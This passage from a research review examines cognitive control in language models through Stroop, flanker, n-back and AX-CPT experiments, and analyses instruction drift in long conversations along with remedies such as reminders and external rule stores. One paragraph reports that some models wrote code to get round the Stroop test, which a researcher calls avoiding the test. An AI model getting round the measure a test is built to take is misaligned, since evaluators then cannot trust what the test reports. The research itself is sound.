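These averages don't show the large effect of model size. Across all 54 models, the word intruded 33 percentage points more often than in people. Among the nine models with at least 27 billion parameters, the excess was 9 points, and only four made more of these errors than people. All the models use attention, so a weakness that mostly disappears in the larger ones is unlikely to be built into attention.

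Two other tasks gave less clear results. In the flanker task, people identify the item in the middle of a row and ignore its neighbours. Conflicting neighbours raised the models' error rate by 12.5 percentage points and people's by 5.9, but the difference could be due to chance. In the go/no-go task, which requires a response to one colour and none to another, models responded wrongly on 25 per cent of no-go trials and people on 21 per cent. None of the nine largest models made this mistake, but that doesn't show that they have better control than people, because the models had no deadline, while people have to respond quickly and may have a finger ready to move.

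If models had a general ability to control their responses, their scores on related tasks should help predict one another. Hou and colleagues sorted the 13 tasks into five groups, one of them cognitive control, and tried to predict each model family's score on one task from its scores on the others. Giving extra weight to tasks from the same group did not reliably improve the predictions, and about 15 per cent of random groupings did at least as well. People's scores on different control tasks also correlate weakly, so a Stroop score is a poor guide to how a model or a person will do on another task.

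No people took the text versions. The human figures come from earlier studies with timed displays and key presses, so some of the gap between models and people may come from the difference in format.

### Long lists of coloured words

People can name ink colours accurately through a long list. In *Deficient executive control in transformer attention* (PNAS Nexus, 2026), Suketu Patel, Hongbin Wang and Jin Fan tested whether GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, both released in 2024, can too. Dolan (2026) describes the method in *Advanced AI models suffer a near-total collapse on classic psychology test*. Each model saw an image of 1 to 40 words and had to read the words or name their colours. In some lists the words matched their colours, in others they conflicted with them, and some lists mixed the two. Other lists contained words unrelated to colour, or only strings of the letter X.

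*AI fails classic attention test*, the PNAS Nexus press release, reports that when every word conflicted with its colour, GPT-4o named 91 per cent of the colours correctly in lists of five words, 57 per cent in lists of ten and 15 per cent in lists of forty. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy was stable up to twenty words but fell to 24 per cent at forty. In lists that mixed matching and conflicting words, accuracy on the conflicting ones dropped to nearly zero. Dolan gives lower figures for forty words, 1 per cent for GPT-4o and 10 per cent for Claude, which probably come from the mixed lists.

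News reports name different models. Neuroscience News' *Stroop Test Exposes Inherent LLM Flaw* leads with GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5, while TechRadar's *AIs like ChatGPT fall apart in classic Stroop psychological test* describes a study of GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. All the detailed figures are for the two older models. The press release reports only that the other three, which date from 2025 and are themselves older than today's leading models, gave similar results.

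The models named the colours of the X strings almost perfectly, so they could identify the colours and keep track of their position in a long list. They made mistakes when there was a colour word to read. Patel told Dolan that the models lack a mechanism that gives a goal priority over competing information "from the outset, proactively". The paper's abstract, which Neuroscience News reprints, describes the result as a failure to increase control as interference rises.

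But a model could fail in this way without losing its goal. Forty colour names take only around a hundred tokens to write, so dilution during the reply is an unlikely cause. The model's own mistakes may matter more. Once it has read out a few words instead of naming their colours, those answers act as examples that make further reading more likely. The other words in the image may also interfere when the model selects each answer, even if it still represents the instruction correctly.

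People prepare more when conflict is frequent, so they should find a conflicting word easier in a list where every word conflicts than in a mixed list, where only some do. The models showed the same pattern. This looks like proactive control, but it could also come from the models imitating their own earlier answers. Correct answers always differ from the words when every word conflicts, but some match in a mixed list, so the model's earlier answers are a less consistent example of ignoring the words.

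*Measuring Cognitive Control Vision Language Models* (2025) found that GPT-4o could override a habitual response in standard conflict tasks but was still prone to errors on harder "squared" versions, in which conflicts occur at more than one level. In January 2025, Patel and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet an image of ten colour words, each printed in a conflicting colour. Without any instructions, it identified the Stroop task but got only seven of the ten colours right.

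Patel told Dolan that the researchers do not claim language models are incapable of the task, and that more training data would probably help. Some models wrote and ran code to identify the colours, and usually solved the task perfectly when they did. Patel regards this as avoiding the test, like a person who blurs their vision so as not to read the words. That objection is reasonable if the test is meant to measure how well a model resists reading. It matters less for predicting whether a model will follow an instruction in ordinary use, where it can often reason or run code.

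### Large memory, weak control

People with greater working-memory capacity tend to have better cognitive control, which fits Braver's view that maintaining a goal uses that capacity. In *Strong Memory, Weak Control*, presented at the EACL conference in March 2026, de Langis, Park and colleagues looked for the same link in six models from the Gemma 2, Llama 3.1 and Qwen2 families, all released in 2024.

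The models had no trouble storing information. All six could repeat 50 digits almost perfectly, whereas people manage about seven. On a harder task that alternates checking sums with remembering numbers, the models scored between 92 and 99 per cent, compared with about 53 per cent for people.

The models did much worse at ignoring distractors. In a flanker task with letters, they were right on only 40 to 60 per cent of trials where the neighbouring letters indicated a different answer from the middle one, compared with 93 to 96 per cent for people. There were two possible answers, so this was about as good as guessing. Llama 3.1 8B, for example, scored 47 per cent on these trials and 94 per cent when all the letters indicated the same answer. Even when models answered correctly, they gave the right answer a lower probability if the neighbouring letters conflicted with it.

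De Langis and colleagues also used a card-sorting task. Unlike following a rule stated in the prompt, this task requires working out a rule from feedback and noticing when it changes. Healthy adults sort about 77 per cent of the cards correctly. The six models sorted between 12 and 52 per cent correctly, depending on the model and the prompt. They rarely kept using an old rule, which is people's most common mistake, but they made many other errors. In some models, accuracy rose slightly after a change of rule and then dropped while the new rule was still in force. De Langis and colleagues suggest that these models had forgotten the rule, but the models may never have worked it out properly.

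Reasoning before answering helped a great deal with the flanker task. A version of Llama 3.1 8B trained to reason scored 91 per cent on conflicting trials, perhaps because it wrote out the relevant letter just before answering. If conflict triggered extra control, the reasoning should have been longer on conflicting trials, but it was equally long on trials without conflict. This is slight evidence against reactive control, though the models wrote several hundred tokens even on very easy trials, so the length may be a result of training. Reasoning helped little with card sorting, and some models were still reasoning after 30,000 tokens.

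De Langis and colleagues found no human-like relationship between memory capacity and performance on the control tasks. Six models are too few to rule out such a relationship, but the gap between near-perfect storage and near-chance flanker scores is large. A long context can therefore make a model worse at following an instruction without filling its memory.

### The right item, read wrongly

Gong's *n*-back experiments, from October 2026, suggest that language models miss matches because other letters interfere. The 15 models, from the Pythia, GPT-2 and Qwen2.5 families, usually located the right letter even when they missed a match. Weakening the influence of the other letters helped a lot, but sharpening the models' attention made little difference.

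Gong also traced where the missed matches went wrong. On 41 to 57 per cent of them, the most important attention heads focused on the right item, but their output already favoured the wrong answer. On another 27 to 43 per cent, the heads' output favoured the right answer, but later layers lost that preference.

Lures produced a different kind of error. On more than 90 per cent of the trials where a model wrongly accepted a lure, a neighbouring item, usually the lure itself, had received more attention than the target position. The heads search for the current letter, and the lure is where it appears. The model then wrongly counted the letter as a match, although at two places back a classifier could tell from the model's hidden states on 95 per cent of these trials that the letter was in the wrong place. When Gong erased half of the information about the competing letters' identity, false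 alarms fell from between 20 and 30 per cent to about 10 per cent, and correct matches barely changed. Erasing an equally large, randomly chosen part of the hidden states had almost no effect, so the benefit came from weakening the letters' identity. With the competing letters weakened, the largest model, Qwen2.5 14B, scored higher at three places back (a d′ of 3.38) than it had unaided at two places back (2.42). This isn't a practical remedy, because the experimenter has to know which letter is the target. But two-layer transformers that Gong trained only on this task did not get worse as the distance increased, so the architecture doesn't make the problem unavoidable.

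Hou and colleagues found a different pattern of errors on the same task. At two places back, their models wrongly accepted ordinary non-matching letters 33 per cent of the time, compared with 7 per cent for people and 4 per cent for Gong's models. Differences in method may explain much of this. Gong showed each model three solved sequences and the correct answers to earlier items, and used separate sequences to correct for a general preference for one answer. Hou and colleagues scored each answer as given and left the model's own earlier answers in view. A high rate of false alarms can come from a bias towards answering "match" or a misunderstanding of the task, as well as from poor control.

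Interference at readout could also explain the Stroop errors. A model might represent the instruction to name the colour, find the colour, and still answer with the word because the word has more influence on the output. In people, proactive control is thought to prevent this by weakening the irrelevant word before it can compete, much as Gong weakened the competing letters by hand. Neither Stroop experiment traced the errors inside the models, so this explanation is untested for that task.

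### Why AY and BX errors do not transfer

The AX-CPT separates the two modes of control better than the Stroop task does, so it seems a natural test for a language model. Neuro-bot describes one attempt in *I’m sharing a small public release around two AX-CPT-style LLM experiments*, a post on Hugging Face, a website for sharing models and data. The post reports that in some summaries of the data, the context window made more difference than a condition involving monitoring. Accuracy also seemed to depend on the type of the preceding trial. But the post names no models and gives no AY or BX error rates, and neuro-bot calls the work "a minimal exploratory release, not a strong intervention claim". The release shows that the task can be adapted for a model, but not which mode any model uses.

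Even a full set of error rates would not be enough to tell which mode a language model uses, because AY and BX errors distinguish the two modes only under conditions that apply to people but not to language models.

People can no longer see the cue when the probe appears, so they must either have kept it in mind or recall it then. A language model can still read the cue in its context. A model that makes no errors on BX trials might therefore have carried the cue forward through the delay, or might have read it only when it needed to answer. If the model does make a BX error, it could have located the cue correctly and still answered wrongly because of interference at readout.

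Response times, which help to identify reactive control in people, have no equivalent in language models either. A model that answers in a single token performs the same number of operations whether the trial is easy or hard. De Langis and colleagues used the probability of the correct answer instead. This measure can reveal interference, since a conflicting cue lowers the probability, but it can't show when the model used the cue.

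People save effort by waiting for the probe, but a standard transformer doesn't, because it computes attention at every token anyway. It also produces its answer only after the Y is in its context, so it has no prepared movement to stop. A low rate of AY errors is therefore weak evidence that a model didn't prepare.

### A proposed AX-CPT for language models

The design proposed here would measure preparation before the probe appears and control which tokens can attend to the cue. It requires an open-weight transformer with full attention in every layer, because recurrent layers could carry information about the cue to later tokens even when attention to it is blocked.

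Each context would begin with the rule and 40 solved trials, in the same proportions Gonthier and colleagues used with people: 16 AX, 4 AY, 4 BX and 16 BY. From these trials, the model would learn to predict an X after an A and to associate X with the target answer. A single test trial would follow, with a cue, filler text, a probe and a space for the answer.

New symbols would replace the letters in every context, so that the model couldn't rely on descriptions of the AX-CPT in its training data. The two answer words would also swap roles in half of the contexts, because a model might favour one answer regardless of its meaning. When Hou and colleagues asked 51 models to bet a low or high amount on their answers, 30 chose the same letter at least 90 per cent of the time, even when the letters' meanings were swapped.

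The filler would be either 20 or 2,000 tokens long and consist of either ordinary prose or symbols from the task. The prose filler would show the effect of length, and the symbols would add interference of the kind Gong found. The filler would be identical after A and B cues, so that only the cue could cause any difference between A and B trials.

The experimenter would also vary access to the cue, in every layer:

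| Setting | Can the filler tokens read the cue? | Can the probe and answer tokens read the cue? |
|---|---|---|
| Full access | Yes | Yes |
| Blocked after the delay | Yes | No |
| Blocked during the delay | No | Yes |
| Blocked throughout | No | No |

The fifth setting would be a control that blocks the probe and answer tokens from attending to a piece of filler the same length as the cue. This would show how much harm blocking attention does in general.

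Each combination of filler and access setting would have 1,000 test trials, 250 of each type, and 200 calibration trials in the 40/10/10/40 mix to correct for a general preference for one answer. Gong used the same numbers for each model and distance. Four fillers and five access settings would require 20,000 test trials and 4,000 calibration trials per model. Reusing the same trials in every access setting would make the comparisons more precise. At a true error rate of 10 per cent, 250 trials give a standard error of 1.9 percentage points, compared with 9.5 points for the ten AY or BX trials that many human participants complete.

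To measure preparation, the experimenter would copy the context at the end of the filler, add a neutral symbol in place of the probe, and read the probabilities of the two answer words. The original trial would then continue from the end of the filler as if nothing had happened. The response bias is

bias = ln[P(target) / P(non-target)] after A − ln[P(target) / P(non-target)] after B

Suppose the model gives the target answer a probability of 0.8 after an A and 0.1 after a B, and the non-target answer the rest. The bias is 1.39 − (−2.20), or about 3.6. It would be zero if the cue had no influence. Answer probabilities are also a better measure of what the model expects than its own report. On a set of general-knowledge questions, Hou and colleagues found that answer probabilities distinguished models' right answers from wrong ones about as well as people's confidence ratings do, while the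 models' stated confidence did worse.

A bias would prove little if the model had full access to the cue, because the answer space could itself prompt the model to look up the cue. If the bias remains when access to the cue is blocked after the delay, the filler tokens must have relayed the cue's influence.

Proactive control, reactive control and constant re-reading lead to different predictions. Constant re-reading fits neither of Braver's modes, because the model carries nothing forward and doesn't need a trigger for retrieval.

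| Measurement | Proactive: the filler carries the cue forward | Reactive: the probe triggers retrieval | Constant re-reading of the cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bias before the probe, cue blocked after the delay | Clearly above zero | About zero | About zero |
| BX errors, cue blocked after the delay | Few | Nearly all trials | Nearly all trials |
| BX errors, cue blocked during the delay | More than with full access | No change | No change |
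| Information the probe takes directly from the cue, with full access | Little | More for X than for Y | Similar for X and Y |

If the model is reactive, BX errors should approach 100 per cent and AY errors should stay near zero, because without the cue it can rely only on the pattern in the solved trials. In those trials, 80 per cent of Xs followed an A, so the model should give the target answer to every X and the non-target answer to every Y. The same error rates should appear when the cue is blocked throughout, whichever mode the model normally uses. If they don't, information about the cue is getting through by some other route.

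For the last row of the table, the experimenter would multiply each attention weight by its value vector, because weights alone can mislead. If the cue contributes more on BX trials than on AX trials, conflict is probably triggering retrieval. If the cue contributes equally on AX and BX trials, and more than on trials with a Y probe, the X is probably triggering retrieval by association.

If relay fades with distance, longer prose filler should reduce the bias, and symbols should reduce it further if they replace or obscure the information the filler carries. If the model instead relies on retrieval at the probe, 2,000 tokens of prose may have little effect on performance, but filler full of symbols should cause BX errors even with full access.

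A model could also use both routes. If so, it would still answer mostly correctly when the cue was blocked only during the delay or only after it, and its performance would collapse only when the cue was blocked throughout. Ordinary error rates cannot distinguish these possibilities. In Shvartsman and colleagues' simulations of the human task, the difference between AY and BX performance depends on both how quickly the memory of the cue fades and how strongly the person retrieves it, so different combinations can produce the same score. Blocking access at different times would test retention and retrieval separately.

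Even a clear proactive result would need a further check, because the first few filler tokens might copy the cue and the model might look up that copy when the probe appears. To test this, the experimenter could also block those tokens after the delay. If the answers remained correct, later filler tokens must also have carried the information.

The filler might also carry a prepared answer instead of the cue, and the human task has the same ambiguity. Revealing the two answer words only after the filler would prevent the model from preparing a particular word, but it could still have decided in advance that a B calls for the non-target answer.

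## What the two modes predict about instruction drift

Suppose a travel company's chatbot has two rules in its system prompt: "Use metric units" and "If asked about price, give euros". A customer spends fifty exchanges planning a walking holiday in Scotland. The customer's question about price triggers the euro rule. The metric rule is a standing rule that applies whenever a distance, weight or temperature comes up.

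If the chatbot depends on retrieval, the euro rule should last longer than the metric rule. When the customer asks the price of a hostel, the question resembles the wording of the euro rule, so the model's queries should match the rule's keys well. The cue for the metric rule is less obvious. When the customer asks whether the walk is hard, the only cue is the model's own unfinished reply, "It's about eight". If the chatbot instead carries its rules forward, it has to maintain both over the same fifty exchanges, so the euro rule has no advantage.

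Suppose a developer deletes both rules after thirty exchanges but keeps the vectors already stored for the rest of the conversation's text. The customer then asks about a price for the first time. If the model answers in euros, the vectors for later tokens must have carried the rule. The metric rule would be a poor test because the conversation already contains many distances in kilometres, and the model could copy the unit from them.

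The model might also re-read its rules constantly. The three possibilities lead to different predictions:

| | Retrieval when needed | Maintenance | Constant re-reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules with a visible trigger | Outlast standing rules | No advantage | No advantage |
| A bare pointer, such as "remember your instructions" | Compliance recovers at once | Little help once the goal is lost | Little help, because the model is already reading them |
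| Restating the rule in full | Compliance recovers at once | Compliance recovers, then declines again under load | Compliance improves, because there is more of the rule to read |
| Adding text | Hurts most if it competes with the rule | Hurts if it adds to the load | Hurts in proportion to length |
| Deleting the rule | Compliance stops | Compliance continues | Compliance stops |

### How much models drift

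Models still miss many instructions in long conversations. *ComplexIF* (2026) tested 14 models on conversations with several instructions. The strongest, Gemini 3.1 Pro, satisfied every instruction on 48.4 per cent of the tasks that a program could check, and the average was 25.1 per cent. Yet leading models score near the maximum on tests with a single exchange.

These figures don't measure drift directly, because a model fails the whole task if it misses one instruction. A model that met each of five independent instructions 86.5 per cent of the time would satisfy all five on 48.4 per cent of tasks. The models also struggled with precise formatting before the benchmark combined instructions, so some of these failures would occur in a first reply.

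Measuring drift requires tracking how well a model follows the same instructions over time. *StateWise* (2026) did this in 240 conversations with Llama 3.1 8B, which followed 88.7 per cent of its current instructions in its first reply and 65.3 per cent in its eighth.

Larger models vary widely in how well they keep following instructions. *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents* (Gamage, 2026) tested 12 models on eight formatting rules in a simulated debugging session of up to 25 turns. GPT-4o broke at least one rule in nearly every conversation, even at turn 5, so its main problem was poor compliance from the start. Gemma 4 31B broke a rule in only 2 of 363 conversations. Gamage could not establish why, but the result shows that a model can go 25 turns with almost no drift.

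### Competing text and length

Robinette, Hard and colleagues (2026), in *We Are What We Repeatedly Do*, separated the effect of competing text from that of length. They gave four open-weight models 28 instructions, such as to answer in bullet points or never to use the word "hate". They filled the conversation with ready-made questions and answers, and edited every answer to either follow or break the instruction. The model wrote only the final reply. The instruction appeared in the first user message, in every user message or not at all.

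These are the results for Llama 3 70B:

| Earlier replies | Where the instruction appears | Compliance at 10 turns | Compliance at 50 turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| All follow it | Nowhere | 51% | 59% |
| All follow it | First message | 83% | 78% |
| All follow it | Every message | 92% | 85% |
| All break it | Nowhere | 17% | 9% |
| All break it | First message | 59% | 16% |
| All break it | Every message | 76% | 31% |

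When the instruction was in the first message, forty extra turns lowered the model's compliance by 6 percentage points if its earlier replies had followed the instruction and by 43 points if they had broken it. The other three models also complied much less after replies that broke the instruction, although in Gemma 2 27B the drop was no larger at 50 turns than at 10. Competing text therefore reduced compliance far more than length did, as the retrieval account predicts. But fifty turns came to fewer than 5,000 tokens, so length had little opportunity to reduce compliance.

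The last row is hard to explain as a failure of retrieval. The instruction was in the final message, next to the question, but 49 violating replies still reduced compliance to 31 per cent. The model probably retrieved the instruction but followed the examples. This resembles the interference that Gong found in the *n*-back task.

Gamage tested much longer additions, giving the model descriptions of 20 cloud-computing tools, about 10,000 tokens, in some conversations. These raised the share of conversations with at least one broken rule by 13 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 7 points for Llama 3.3 70B. Gamage then replaced them with longer descriptions of monitoring tools that had little to do with the task. These produced only 38 per cent of the original increase in Gemini and none of it in Llama.

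The meaning of the added text therefore mattered more than its length, which is evidence against simple dilution, Gamage's explanation for drift. However, the cloud tools did not contradict any rule, so they may have competed with the rules only by being relevant to the debugging.

In Mistral Large 3, extra length also had less effect as the conversation went on. At turn 5, the tool descriptions reduced compliance with a rule against bullet points from 73 to 50 per cent. By turn 25, compliance was 20 per cent with or without the tool descriptions.

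The maintenance account predicts that a second task will also weaken compliance. *Extraneous Cognitive Load in Large Language Models* (Gupta, Liu and Zou, 2026) provides some related evidence from five open-weight models, which were given reasoning problems together with other demands. Remembering a three-word sequence did not reduce accuracy on maths problems (88.5 per cent, against 88.3 without it), but counting keywords reduced it to 82.2 per cent. On analogies, remembering the words reduced accuracy from 45.0 to 38.5 per cent.

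Holding extra material therefore does not reduce a model's performance by a fixed amount. Shuffling the statements of different maths problems together reduced accuracy much more, from 89.5 to 55.1 per cent, without adding any text. These models were solving problems rather than following a standing instruction, so the results only suggest what kind of load might cause drift.

### Compliance without the instruction

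Llama 3 70B complied 59 per cent of the time after fifty compliant turns even when the instruction had never been in its context. The model could not have been maintaining an instruction it had never received, so it must have been copying the earlier replies or complying by accident, although the result resembles the lasting compliance that maintenance predicts.

Comparing types of instruction distinguishes these explanations. For style rules, such as starting every reply with a certain word, Llama complied 58 per cent of the time after compliant replies and 3 per cent after unedited ones. For the other rules, most of them prohibitions, the figures were 61 and 63 per cent. A reply that avoids the word "hate" looks like any other reply, so the model can't learn the rule from it.

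Prohibitions are therefore a cleaner test of how long the instruction itself has an effect. With earlier replies unedited, stating a prohibition once raised compliance by an average of 9 percentage points at 10 turns and 4 points at 50 across the four models. Stating it in every message raised compliance by 16 and 12 points. This suggests that an instruction loses influence with distance, but with only 150 answers per model in each condition, the decline could be due to chance.

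Gamage makes a similar argument about copying. Mistral Large 3 included a required incident number in every final report, even at turn 25, while its compliance with the rule against bullet points fell from 73 to 20 per cent. Each incident number gives the model an example to copy in its next reply, but obeying a prohibition adds no visible example.

Gamage's broader conclusion, that prohibitions decay while requirements persist, fits the data less well. Mistral almost never broke its rules against writing in the first person or using the word "however", and Qwen 3.5 left out a required closing tag more than half the time. Mistral most often broke its rules against bullet points and code blocks, which models habitually use in technical reports. Each violation also adds an example of the forbidden format to the context. The strength of the habit may therefore matter as much as whether the rule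 forbids or requires something.

These studies didn't delete an instruction partway through while keeping the vectors of later tokens, so they leave relay untested.

### What reminders restore

*Drift No More?* tested whether drift keeps growing and whether reminders reverse it. At each turn, it measured how far a model's predicted probabilities diverged from those of GPT-4.1, given the same conversation and goal. In one task, models rewrote a passage for eight turns under fixed rules requiring three bullet points, a formal tone and 100 to 200 words, while the user asked for an increasingly informal style. In another, models played customers with fixed goals in simulated shops and airlines.

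Divergence fluctuated but did not keep growing. The paper interprets this as an equilibrium, which it estimates from how the change from one turn to the next depends on the current divergence *D*:

change in *D* = *a* + *bD*
equilibrium = −*a*/*b*

For Llama 3.1 8B, *a* was 29.2 and *b* was −1.43, which gives an equilibrium of 20.4. The paper takes the negative *b* as evidence of a force that pulls the model back when it drifts too far. But *b* would be about −1 even if *D* were random noise around a constant average, because a value that is high by chance is usually followed by a lower one, and the estimate for Llama 3.1 70B was −1.05. The results therefore show that divergence did not grow over a few turns, but not that anything was correcting it.

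Reminders of the goal at turns 4 and 7 reduced the simulated customers' average divergence by 6 to 12 per cent. They also raised another model's ratings of how well the customers kept to their goals from 2.7–2.9 to 3.3–3.4 out of 5. Divergence usually dropped straight after a reminder but sometimes then rose again. Reminders did not reliably lower the equilibrium, the level at which drift settles. Its estimated value fell from 20.4 to 17.6 for the 8B model but rose from 14.8 to 15.7 for the 70B model.

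*SEQUOR* (2026) tested models in 1,400 longer conversations of 50 turns each. Resetting the instructions partway through restored the models' initial performance, but accuracy then declined faster than before. The quick recovery is consistent with retrieval. The faster decline suggests that the earlier text in the conversation continued to interfere, since accuracy should have declined at the same rate after the reset if only distance from the instruction mattered.

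Robinette and colleagues tested recovery from a single mistake. They inserted one violating reply five turns before the end of an otherwise compliant conversation, and repeated the instruction whenever the model then broke it. In 50-turn conversations, these reminders raised Gemma 2 27B's compliance from 32 to 76 per cent, while rewriting the faulty replies without repeating the instruction raised it only to 40 per cent. For this model, restoring the instruction helped more than removing the bad examples. Llama 3 70B complied 76 per cent of the time without help, so it had less to gain, and reminders raised its compliance to 83 per cent.

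### Pointers, restatements and corrections

*Prompting Against Persona Drift* (Leins, Haase et al., 2026) compared reminders that differed in both timing and content. Four models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, played a student with symptoms of attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) who was telling a friend about the school day. Each of the 1,200 conversations had 28 turns, 14 of them the student's. After every four turns, four models rated the student's symptoms on a scale from 0 to 54. Without intervention, the average rating fell from 27.5 to 7.6 and showed no sign of levelling off by the end.

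The researchers tried three kinds of message. A pointer told the model to remember the persona in its system prompt, without describing it. A restatement repeated the whole persona. A correction, written by another model, described which symptoms the student was showing too little or too much. The researchers sent pointers and restatements either on a fixed schedule, after turns 8, 16 and 24, or whenever the rating had moved about 4.3 points from its starting value. They sent corrections only when the rating had moved that far.

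| Message | Timing | Fall in rating per four turns, after turn 8 | Reduction in drift |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 2.39 | – |
| Pointer | Fixed | 1.86 | 22% |
| Pointer | When drift appears | 1.74 | 27% |
| Restatement | Fixed | 1.56 | 35% |
| Restatement | When drift appears | 1.47 | 38% |
| Correction | When drift appears | 0.32 | 87% |

The pointer is the most informative message because it contains almost nothing about the persona. On the fixed schedule, ratings fell by an average of 0.6 points across periods that included a pointer and 4.8 points across periods that did not. The models could evidently still use the persona once something directed them to it, as the retrieval account predicts. A pointer should not have helped if the models had been maintaining the persona and then lost it, with no way to go back to the system prompt. It should also have made little difference if they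 were already reading the system prompt fully at every token.

Restatements worked somewhat better than pointers, so finding the persona may not have been the only difficulty. Corrections worked best, which suggests that the models also had trouble turning a general description into suitable behaviour at that point in the conversation. But corrections used the same rating items that measured success and also drew on the recent conversation, so their advantage can't be attributed to any one feature.

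Waiting for a monitor to detect drift before intervening made no reliable difference overall. This timing resembles reactive control, and the monitor detects drift much as the anterior cingulate cortex is thought to detect conflict. Leins and colleagues point out that such a system can't respond until a deviation is large enough to notice, whereas a fixed schedule can intervene earlier. The monitor also intervened more often, typically sending four restatements or five pointers, compared with three on the fixed schedule.

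Each message helped only briefly because the researchers removed it from the context after one reply. Later replies could still draw on the text of the improved reply, but not on vectors computed while the message was present, since the software would normally recompute those once the message was gone. The experiment therefore shows that one improved reply isn't enough to stop the decline, but not whether a reminder left in the context would have a lasting effect through relay.

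### Rules tied to a trigger

None of these studies tests whether the euro rule would outlast the metric rule. Robinette and colleagues included three rules with a trigger, such as answering "ACCESS GRANTED" to one particular question, but they report the results together with those for twelve prohibitions.

*TriggerBench* (2026) focuses on constraints that become relevant only after a later event. For instance, a user mentions putting an item in the boot of a car, and the model should warn the user if a later plan puts the item at risk. Other tests involve if-then rules, or returning to a suspended task after a distraction such as a maths problem.

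A system that searched the earlier conversation for relevant passages scored only 51.6 per cent on this benchmark, according to *Memory That Looks Forward* (2026). *TriggerBench* attributes the failures to triggers that share little wording or meaning with the constraint. That system used a separate search program, so the score doesn't measure how well attention finds a constraint still in the context. But it suggests that a trigger has to match the stored rule, as it does in people. "How much is the hostel?" should bring back the euro rule more reliably than "Can I afford a third night?"

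*PM-Bench* (2026) adapts *Virtual Week*, a board game that tests whether people remember delayed intentions during a simulated week. Psychologists distinguish intentions tied to an event, such as passing on a message when a colleague arrives, from intentions tied to a time, such as making a call at three o'clock. A model that depends on retrieval should do worse on intentions tied to a time, unless something in the context states the time.

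The travel chatbot's rules have different triggers, but the model may also have a stronger habit of writing miles than of quoting prices in pounds. A fair test would state each rule, including the one about euros, with and without a condition, as in "If asked about distance, use metric units" and "Use metric units". It would keep the questions the same and leave distances and prices out of the earlier text.

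### Rehearsing instructions in written reasoning

People can keep a goal active by repeating it to themselves. A language model can do something similar by restating its instructions in written reasoning before it answers. This puts a copy of them close to the reply, which should help if the original has become hard to retrieve.

*StateWise* had Llama 3.1 8B write out which instructions were currently in force before each reply. The share of instructions the model followed fell by 21 percentage points, and its lists were completely correct only 0.3 per cent of the time. It left out rules, invented others from the content of the task, and never listed any rule as withdrawn. A faulty restatement can therefore replace a good instruction with a bad one. A stronger model might write more accurate lists, but the same risk applies whenever a model relies on its own summary. *StateWise* concluded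 that a program should compile the list instead.

Ordinary reasoning can also reduce compliance. *When Thinking Fails* (2025) compared how much attention models gave to the instruction when they answered directly and when they reasoned first. Reasoning usually reduced this attention, and the reduction was larger when reasoning caused the model to break an instruction it would otherwise have followed. Longer reasoning was not more harmful, though, which counts against dilution as the main cause and suggests that the content of the reasoning may matter more than its length.

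*When Built-in Thinking Helps and Hurts* (2026) cites work in which training models to write down thoughts before answering improved their general instruction following, but also several studies in which reasoning reduced compliance. It suggests asking which types of instruction reasoning helps and which it hurts. On the retrieval account, reasoning should help most when it mentions the relevant rule just before the model needs it. Reasoning that deals only with the user's problem adds competing text and may reduce compliance.

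Attending more to an instruction may also make a model worse at the task, as it did with SpotLight. *On the Paradoxical Interference between Instruction-Following and Task Solving* (2026) examined seven models doing maths problems with extra constraints. The models usually attended more to the constraint when they failed than when they succeeded. The constraint may have distracted them from the maths, as an actively maintained goal can distract a person. But difficult problems might also make a model attend more to the constraint, and the correlation can't show which is the cause.

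### Managing instructions outside the model

A developer can also let software keep track of the instructions, so that compliance depends less on what the model retrieves or maintains. Hong, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Rhea*, describe a system that does this in two steps:

1. It identifies instructions meant to apply to the whole conversation, using keywords and a small language model, and places them at the start of the context for every reply.
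2. It compares the user's latest message with each earlier exchange. It keeps the most relevant exchanges in full, compresses the model's replies in moderately relevant ones and leaves out the rest.

The system stores instructions separately because searching by relevance would often miss them. For example, a rule to begin every reply with the letter "o" has nothing in common with a question about sport, so a search based on the question would not find the rule. In several tests with Mistral 7B, the system improved overall accuracy by 1.04 points on a 10-point scale.

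The improvement doesn't show that the model maintains instructions, because software does that in this system. Much of the improvement may come from removing irrelevant replies, since a system prompt is already at the start of the context in ordinary use. A model can also fail to follow an instruction that is kept in its context. In an example from *Role-aware Heuristic Episodic Attention for Conversational LLMs* (2026), which uses the same approach, the model had to start every reply with "r", and the instruction stayed in the context throughout. The model followed it at turn 1, failed at turn 4 and succeeded again at turn 10, while a model without the system failed at turns 4 and 10.

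*Prospective Memory for Proactive LLM Agents* (2026) describes a different kind of store, which supports retrieval. It holds future intentions, checks whether a cue has appeared, and then decides separately whether to act on it. It performed better than existing memory systems on delayed intentions while limiting unnecessary interruptions. For the travel chatbot, such a store would suit the euro rule better than the metric rule, which has to apply in almost every reply.

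Developers can also maintain an influence artificially by applying it at every token. *DIAL* (2026) compared steering a model towards a concept at every token with naming the concept once in the prompt. Steering preserved the concept better over ten turns, and combining it with a restatement of the concept in every message worked best. But steering alone did not prevent drift. Its overall score was 0.75 by turn 10, while a version also trained on long contexts stayed between 1.33 and 1.49.

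Models can do some of this management themselves. In *Language Models Can Control Their Own Attention*, Ho, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) asked models to state in their reasoning which parts of a long document they needed. The software then blocked attention to the other parts until the model asked for them. Gemma 4 31B read 46 per cent fewer tokens in total and lost 1.4 percentage points of accuracy, while Qwen 3.6 27B read 20 per cent fewer and lost 2.1 points.

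This lets a model control when it retrieves information, which ordinary attention does not. But Ho and colleagues always kept the question and instructions visible, and they were testing efficiency rather than drift. A model that could also hide its instructions would need a trigger to bring them back, which is the same problem reactive control faces in people. It might be safer to let the model hide its own earlier violations, since those do so much damage in the experiments by Robinette and colleagues.

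### A learned preference for recent messages

Drift might also occur because developers train models to give recent messages priority. Users often want this. For example, someone who asks for a formal letter and later asks for a friendlier one expects the second request to win. But a model trained this way could find an old instruction and still give it too little weight.

Some of the drift in *Drift No More?* may be of this kind, because the user kept asking for a less formal style. The model had to choose between two current requests, so choosing the later one doesn't show that it had lost track of the earlier one.

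A reminder should help on either account, because it is both a cue and a recent message. Other observations would distinguish them:

| Observation | Preference for recent messages | Retrieval failure |
|---|---|---|
| Later messages have nothing to do with the rule | The rule persists | The rule may still fade |
| A recent message quotes the rule without asking the model to follow it | Little recovery | Compliance recovers |
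| The rule fails | The model does what recent messages favour | The model returns to its habits |
| The user withdraws a rule | The rule stays withdrawn | The old rule may return |

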